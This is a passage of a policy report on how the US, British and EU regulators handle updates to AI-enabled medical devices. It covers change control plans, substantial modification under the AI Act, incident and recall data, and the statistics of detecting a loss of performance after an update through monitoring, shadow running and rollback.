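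Numan's weight-loss software, another Airlock product, combines biomarker results reviewed by clinicians, a long-term memory of each user and advice tailored to their condition. Workshop participants saw each feature as low-risk, but together the features made a wellness product look like a medical device. Adding up the separate risks is therefore not enough, and a manufacturer has to test the features together. It also has to test the combined effect of successive updates to a shared model.

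### What Britain plans to change

The MHRA published draft regulations on 8 May 2026, as Hill (2026) reported for the consultancy Emergo by UL. They include a PCCP pathway for software, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The government plans to introduce new pre-market rules in 2026, according to *Implementation of the future regulations*. Until those rules take effect, manufacturers can write a PCCP but have no formal legal basis for relying on it.

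The pathway would cover only devices that an Approved Body oversees. That excludes Class I, the lowest risk class, whose manufacturers declare compliance themselves. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports an independent commission's finding that many AI products are in this class. Their makers would not need a PCCP to avoid reassessment, because no Approved Body assesses these products.

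General laboratory tests would also be excluded. One example is PANProfiler Colorectal, which analyses pathology slides. Its manufacturer refined the training data, retrained the model and reported better performance without changing its intended purpose or risk class. The manufacturer concluded that current law could in principle accommodate the update, but found no clear guidance on when an improvement counts as a minor change.

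Some language-model tools are not medical devices. HTN reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, products that only transcribe or summarise clinical conversations for a clinician to review can fall outside device law. The rules on significant change then do not apply, however much the base model changes.

The commission published its recommendations in September 2026. It described regular model updates as best practice, found that the current framework "does not enable this best practice easily", and asked MHRA for a way to manage and authorise changes in advance. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). MHRA has since opened applications for a third phase of the Airlock, which covers monitoring and managing devices after release. The Phase 2 report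 had already recommended formal guidance on PCCPs and significant change.

That guidance will have to define how much change a plan can cover. The possibility of extending one model to new types of cancer without restarting validation each time came up with Octopath, another pathology product. The MHRA considers this conceivable within a PCCP but wants more work on how to do it. This flexibility would suit foundation models and go further than the FDA's examples, in which adding a new diagnosis generally requires a new submission. But validating the model on each new cancer type would not show whether it had become worse at the old ones.

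### Changes under EU device law

EU rules also matter in Great Britain, because it currently accepts CE-marked devices and has consulted on doing so indefinitely. Most AI devices come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), and laboratory tests come under a parallel regulation, the IVDR.

Annex IX, Section 4.10 of the MDR is the main provision on changes to an assessed device. The manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions prescribed for its use, and must inform the notified body before making them. The notified body then decides whether the device needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to its certificate. Annex IX separately requires manufacturers to report plans for substantial changes to their quality system or to the range of devices it covers.

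"Significant change" has a narrower role in the MDR. Under Article 120, devices certified under the older directives can stay on the market for a limited period only if the manufacturer makes no significant change to their design or intended purpose. A company that retrains such a device could therefore lose the transition period.

Section 4.10 covers any change that "could" affect safety, so the duty applies even if the manufacturer hasn't found a loss. Retraining a trunk that serves every function seems to meet this test. An adapter that runs only for a new modality might not affect the old functions, but the manufacturer would have to show that their outputs stayed identical. In practice, the manufacturer makes the first judgement, and if it tests only the target function, it may see no reason to report anything else.

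### Predetermined changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. MDCG, a group of representatives from the member states' device authorities, and the EU's AI Board jointly endorsed a document explaining how the Act fits together with device law (MDCG, 2025). AI devices that need a notified body's assessment under device law generally count as high-risk under the AI Act. They need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which MDCG treats as separate from a change under the MDR.

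Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system "and its performance" are not substantial modifications, provided that the manufacturer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The notified body checks this description at the first assessment. MDCG concludes that such a change should not count as a change to the certified device under Section 4.10 of the MDR either, so one approval would cover the change under both laws.

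Developers update most clinical foundation models by retraining them and releasing a new fixed version. Because these models do not learn continuously in hospitals, the exemption in Article 43(4) may not cover them. The general definition of a substantial modification should still lead to the same result under the AI Act, because it excludes changes planned for in the first assessment. MDCG's conclusion about the MDR less clearly extends to these models, since MDCG bases it on Article 43(4).

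Hidden coupling makes it harder to tell what an approved plan covers. In the chest X-ray example, suppose the notified body has approved a plan to retrain the model with CT scans, and the retraining causes an unplanned 10-point loss on pneumomediastinum. If the plan covers every effect of the retraining, the update needs no new assessment. But if it covers only the changes in performance that the manufacturer described, the loss falls outside it. The words "and its performance" favour the second reading. That reading is also safer for patients, but only if somebody measures the loss.

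MDCG's answers require manufacturers to specify planned changes clearly, state the performance they expect at the start and describe how they will validate later changes. Annex IV of the AI Act also requires them to explain how the system will remain compliant after those changes, which suggests checking the whole system. Neither document sets a margin or sample size, or requires separate results on untargeted functions. The European Commission is due to publish guidelines on substantial modification, and MDCG will then have to consider how they apply to medical devices. MDCG's document is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

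### When the EU rules apply

The dates in MDCG's document are outdated. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The previous date for medical devices was 2 August 2027.

MDCG reasoned that a medical device does not count as high-risk until those rules apply to it. By the same reasoning, the exemption for predetermined changes will not apply to devices before August 2028. Until then, a manufacturer that retrains its model has to rely on Section 4.10 and its notified body's judgement.

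Devices already on the market by August 2028 will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes substantially afterwards. The law firm Cobalt points out that the regulation does not clarify what "substantial" means here. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to finish large updates before the deadline, or to describe later ones as small. If three of these devices share a base model, replacing it in 2029 could bring all three under the high-risk rules.

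The Commission has also proposed amending the MDR and the IVDR, separately from the Digital Omnibus. The text is available from the Council of the EU. Section 4.10 continues to govern changes unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt new wording.

### Comparison with the United States

| | United States | Great Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers reassessment | For 510(k) devices, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | A substantial change, often judged case by case | A change that could affect safety, performance or conditions of use; from August 2028, also a substantial modification |
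| Retesting of untargeted functions | Recommended in PCCPs | No specific rule | No specific rule, but the whole device must remain compliant |
| Who answers for a change in a third-party model | The device manufacturer | The device manufacturer | The device manufacturer, with duties for some suppliers under the AI Act |

The EU's trigger is worded more broadly than the American one for 510(k) devices because it omits the word "significantly". The difference in timing matters more in practice. An American manufacturer with an authorised PCCP can release a planned update without waiting, while its European notified body might still be assessing the same update. American and European hospitals could therefore run different versions of one model for months. The manufacturer could then warn European hospitals of a loss in performance that appeared in American ones, if it looked for such losses.

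The FDA is the most explicit about untargeted functions. Its recommendation to test them is not generally binding, but a manufacturer must carry out any such tests it includes in an authorised PCCP. British delegates reached a similar view about patient groups and downstream effects, but no rule enforces it. In the EU, a notified body could ask for the same tests, but Section 4.10 does not require it to.

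In all three systems, the manufacturer remains responsible for a device that becomes unsafe, even if its supplier is at fault. The systems differ in how much help the manufacturer can expect. The FDA has only discussed a voluntary master file for model developers. Airlock participants noted that a third-party model can change without the manufacturer clearly seeing it, but Britain has no specific solution to this yet.

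The AI Act goes further by requiring suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide (Article 25). This duty will not cover components released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A specialised image encoder that a university releases under such a licence might therefore be exempt, even if several devices depend on it. For medical devices, the duty starts only in August 2028, so until then a manufacturer has to negotiate notice of model changes for itself.

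A further exception covers devices that a hospital makes and uses only internally. MDCG interprets the AI Act as not classing these devices as high-risk, as long as they meet the MDR's conditions for in-house devices. A hospital could then fine-tune a foundation model for its own patients, and later change it again, without a notified body reviewing either version. MDCG has promised more guidance on these devices because of their possible risks.

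## Can monitoring after release detect an unexpected loss?

Monitoring can detect a large loss within weeks if many hospitals run the same version, confirm their patients' diagnoses and pool the results. But regulators rely mainly on reports of individual incidents, and a loss caused by an update is seldom noticeable in any one patient's case.

Suppose an update lowers a chest X-ray model's sensitivity for a rare finding from 90% to 75%. A hospital that takes 40,000 X-rays a year, with the finding on one in 2,000, would see 20 cases a year. The update would increase the number of missed cases from about two a year to five.

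### From a missed finding to a correction

Nobody can notice the loss until a clinician learns that the software was wrong. A radiologist usually catches a false alarm when looking at the X-ray. A patient whose disease the software missed may go home and recover without treatment, or get the diagnosis months later at another hospital. Some patients with a rare disease never get the right diagnosis, so nobody finds out that the software missed it.

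Even when the diagnosis arrives, clinicians may not connect it with the software. A radiologist probably read the same X-ray and missed the finding too, so the hospital may treat the case as a human error. No version of the software detects every case, so one miss doesn't prove a fault. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that puts a patient's risk of a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that doesn't show that the device malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. A fault would be visible only across many patients, but clinicians report incidents one at a time.

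Some missed findings do lead to a report. In January 2019, HeartFlow's heart analysis product gave a patient a negative result. The mistake came to light because the patient later had serious chest pain and was given a CT scan. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its analysts rather than to the software.

Once incident reports arrive, somebody has to sort them by software version and patient group. The number of misses means little without the number of patients examined with each version, which incident reports don't include. The manufacturer then has to identify the update that caused the loss, fix it without causing another loss, and get hospitals to install the fix.

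### Adverse-event reports and recalls

The FDA collects incident reports in a public database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues studied 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. The four largest product categories in the paper's table contain only 82% of the reports, so its claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% cannot be right.

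Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found reports for only 36 of 691 devices. The other 655 may have worked well, or their errors may have gone unnoticed.

Many reports also lack basic details. In the data Babic and colleagues collected, every report lacked the location of the event, 73% lacked information on whether a health professional had made the report, and 32% lacked the date of the event. Without the date, an analyst could not reliably tell whether an event happened before or after an update. According to both reports classified as deaths, the device was not the cause.

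One public case allows a rough comparison before and after an update. Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery that had been on sale for about three years. Before the change, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. It has since received at least 100. These counts do not show that the AI caused the increase, because they do not account for how many operations used each version. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) notes that the FDA does not determine the cause of reported events. TruDi's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no evidence links the AI to any injury.

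Recalls are better evidence of a defect, but they often come late. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, a median of 458 days after authorisation. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice that a manufacturer had published in any of the 18 European countries they searched. They may have missed some matches because product names differ between countries, but manufacturers probably learned of many defects in other ways, such as through their own tests or customers' complaints.

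*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) used a different counting method and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance. The study excluded software updates that the manufacturer had not labelled as recalls, so it would not have counted a loss that a company found and corrected in its next routine release.

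Manufacturers attribute few recalls of AI-enabled devices to software changes. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) examined 162 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 68 to software design, four to a change in software design and three to poor control of software changes. Another 37 were still under investigation. The seven attributed to changes are probably an undercount, because a manufacturer can describe a fault introduced by an update as a software design problem.

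Counting losses by version would require records that link each incident to a release. In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) cite a study in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received version updates, and note that updates and incidents are poorly linked. Public databases make it harder to link them. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) report that most of these databases do not label AI devices as such, and that they keep authorisations, incidents and recalls in separate places.

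Analysts often have no baseline for patient groups either. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices. Only one study gave results by sex, and two by age.

### What manufacturers have to monitor

American rules centre on individual incidents. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days, or five working days if the problem needs urgent action. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients. The FDA can order a study of certain devices after release, but it has no general rule requiring the maker of a 510(k) device to keep measuring the device's accuracy.

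Great Britain and the EU require more planning. New British regulations took effect on 16 June 2025, and they resemble the surveillance rules in the EU's Medical Device Regulation:

| | United States | Great Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Report within 30 days, sooner if urgent | Report within 15 days, sooner if urgent | Report within 15 days, sooner if urgent |
| Surveillance plan | No general requirement | Required | Required |
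| Periodic safety reports | Mainly for high-risk devices | Every one or two years above the lowest risk class | Every one or two years above the lowest risk class |
| Accuracy by subgroup | No general requirement | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement |
| Accuracy on untargeted functions | No general requirement | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement |

An EU surveillance plan must include suitable indicators and thresholds for reassessing a device's benefits and risks. A manufacturer could use sensitivity for each finding and patient group as an indicator, but it could also use the number of complaints. In its periodic reports, it must estimate how many people use the device and describe them, which would help an analyst calculate error rates. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require manufacturers of high-risk devices to collect performance data throughout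 a device's life. Like the surveillance plan rules, this requirement doesn't explicitly mention subgroups.

British and EU manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This duty could expose the hypothetical loss if hospitals report enough misses. Across 50 hospitals, misses rise from 100 to 250 a year. If hospitals report one miss in ten, the manufacturer receives 25 reports a year instead of 10 and could notice the change. If they report one in 100, it receives two or three instead of one.

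### How long it takes to notice a loss

Suppose one hospital confirms every diagnosis and knows that the old version detected 90% of cases. It will raise an alarm if the new version misses at least eight of the first 40 cases. If sensitivity has not changed, there is a 4% chance of a false alarm. If it has fallen to 75%, the hospital has an 82% chance of detecting the drop. At 20 cases a year, the check takes two years.

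Fifty such hospitals see 1,000 cases a year between them, so they can complete the same check in about two weeks:

| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing the loss | One hospital | 50 hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 of 40 cases missed | 4% | 82% | 2 years | 2 weeks |
| At least 21 of 100 cases missed | under 0.1% | 85% | 5 years | 5 weeks |

The stricter rule suits a manufacturer that monitors many functions, because false alarms add up across them. Both rules are designed for a single check of the data. A team that checked every month would need a higher threshold to keep the same risk of a false alarm.

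Pooling also protects patients. If all 50 hospitals monitored separately for two years, the update would cause about 300 extra misses in that time. If they pooled their results and diagnoses were available immediately, it would cause about six before the first check was complete.

Detection would take longer in real hospitals. If follow-up found only half of the missed patients, the loss would appear as a drop in sensitivity from 95% to 86%, and one hospital would need about three and a half years to detect it. Frequent updates also make detection harder, because a hospital that installs a new version every three months sees only five cases per version. If the loss affected only a subgroup with 5% of the cases, one hospital would need 40 years to collect enough of them, while fifty hospitals together would need about ten months.

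Hospitals can pool results only if they use the same model version, decision threshold and definition of the finding. Large networks can do this more easily. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally, which found that false positives had become more common. False positives are easier to measure than missed disease in patients whose diagnoses may never reach the network.

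### Rare diseases and ageing benchmarks

Eye2Gene, a research tool that the MHRA's AI Airlock examined at its February 2026 workshop, would be especially hard to monitor. It analyses retinal scans together with genetic data to help identify inherited retinal disease. Each hospital would see few suitable patients, and genetic tests that could confirm the tool's predictions may take a long time. The correct answer for a patient can also change, because scientists are still linking new genes to these diseases.

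According to the MHRA, delegates agreed that developers of such tools should build the monitoring system and choose its warning signs before release. Otherwise, the developer may find after an incident that nobody saved the scans, the software version or the eventual diagnosis.

When new patients are scarce, developers can test a tool on a fixed benchmark instead, but the benchmark becomes less representative as they extend the tool to more genes, patient groups and types of scanner. Delegates thought developers might have to update the benchmark along with the tool. But scores from before and after an update are not directly comparable. Suppose a tool scores 90% on the genes in the original benchmark and 70% on an equal number of new ones. Its combined score is 80%, although it has not become worse at anything. A later gain on the new genes could then hide a loss on the original ones.

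A developer could avoid this by keeping the original cases as a fixed set and reporting new cases separately. The developer would still have to correct old labels when genetic knowledge changes, and rerun earlier versions on the corrected cases to keep the scores comparable.

### The FDA's monitoring proposals

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA describes three kinds of monitoring, as summarised by Innolitics: periodic re-benchmarking against the thresholds used before release, review of real inputs and outputs by independent clinicians, and monitoring for drift. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA also asks whether software agents could do some of the supervision, and how to divide the work between manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and others. At a meeting in November 2024, the agency's advisers suggested periodic reviews of chat transcripts and a central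 database for errors, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs.

Re-benchmarking would work best on the hypothetical chest X-ray update, if the benchmark included the rare finding. A test on 283 archived cases of the finding would almost certainly detect a fall from 90% to 75%. If the benchmark had no such cases, repeating the test would not reveal the loss.

Clinicians reviewing X-rays at random would probably not detect the loss. A sample of 500 has only a 22% chance of including anyone with the finding, and about a 6% chance of including a case the new version missed. Reviewing X-rays on which two versions disagree would be far more efficient.

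Drift monitoring is the least suitable of the three. An update changes the model's parameters but not the X-rays, so a monitor that only compares recent inputs with earlier ones cannot detect a resulting loss of performance.

Monitoring the model's outputs instead would detect only larger changes. If specificity is 95%, the old version flags about 2,017 of the hospital's 40,000 X-rays a year, nearly all of them false alarms, and the new version flags 2,014. Ordinary variation between years would hide a difference of three.

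### Trading tests before release for monitoring after it

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the manufacturer monitored the device more closely afterwards.

Innolitics, which has argued for this trade since 2024, points out that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, often months before hospitals use the product. Monitoring continues as patients and software change, and it can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Companies also save money before they have any sales. Innolitics has a commercial interest because it sells regulatory and engineering services to these companies, but its point about the limits of early testing is sound. When the FDA asked for ideas on monitoring in 2025, it similarly said that static tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions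 (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

For rare findings, monitoring after release has one advantage over testing before it. A manufacturer might struggle to collect 100 cases before release, but 50 hospitals using the product would see that many in about five weeks.

The main argument against replacing testing with monitoring after release is that patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. Hospitals would detect the loss only after the software had missed more patients, and only if somebody confirmed the diagnoses. Existing incident reports are a poor replacement for testing, since half of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study had no matching public warning.

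Devices with less evidence before release also seem to have had more problems afterwards. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, compared with 2.6% of those with one, but the difference became much less certain after adjustment for other characteristics. Lee and colleagues found that a lack of clinical validation was associated with 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Neither study tested whether closer monitoring can make up for less evidence before release, because the devices with less evidence were not monitored more closely.

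Accepting less testing before release in exchange for monitoring afterward is most defensible when a condition is common, doctors confirm the diagnosis quickly and a short delay does little harm. It is much riskier for a dangerous finding that takes months to confirm. Before the FDA accepts less testing, a manufacturer should have to calculate how long its monitoring would take to detect a serious loss and how many patients the software would miss in that time.

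The discussion paper does not specify how much monitoring each level of risk would require, and formal guidance could take years, according to Covington. The FDA might try the trade on individual devices before then, as it did with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which it began authorising as early as 2020, before Congress had given them a legal basis.

### Running the old and new versions together

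In shadow running, a hospital runs a new version on real patients without showing its results to the clinicians who treat them. The FDA discusses this as a way to test a device before release. The hospital can compare the hidden results with those of the old version on the same X-rays. After release, it can keep the old version running in the background while clinicians use the new one.

Shadow running avoids much of the wait for a diagnosis. In the invented example, at least three patients a year at each hospital have a finding that the old version flags and the new one doesn't. A radiologist who reviews every X-ray on which the versions disagree can find these missed cases within days. If they disagree on 1% of X-rays, the radiologist has about eight to review each week. The reviews have to be prompt because the hospital now has a warning about a patient who may need treatment.

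The method cannot find cases that both versions miss, but the update did not cause those errors. A hidden test also cannot show how clinicians will respond to the new version, such as whether they will trust it on X-rays where the old one was reliable. A single hospital would still see too few cases to measure the size of the loss, so hospitals would also have to share the cases where the two versions disagree.

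A staged release limits the number of patients exposed to an update, at the cost of slower detection. Suppose that confirmed diagnoses arrive six months late and the manufacturer uses the rule of eight misses in 40:

| Hospitals that get the update first | Time until the check is complete | Extra missed cases by then |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 6.5 months | 81 |
| 5 | 11 months | 14 |

The first five hospitals should include the patient groups and scanners found in the others. If they are all large teaching hospitals, a loss that affects only portable X-rays in small clinics may not appear until the full release.

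A manufacturer that confirms a loss can roll the software back to the earlier version. Delegates at the MHRA workshop wanted manufacturers to plan how to tell users about a rollback, and to include any safety-related rollback in their surveillance systems. They also warned that a hospital may be unable to go back to working without AI, because its staffing and routines have changed. Rolling back is easier than removing the AI, but it also removes whatever the update improved.

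Rolling back the update protects future patients, but not those whose findings the new version has already missed. To find them, the hospital should run the old version on every X-ray taken since the update and ask a radiologist to check those that only the old version flags. This requires the hospital to have kept the images, the old software and a record of which version read each X-ray.
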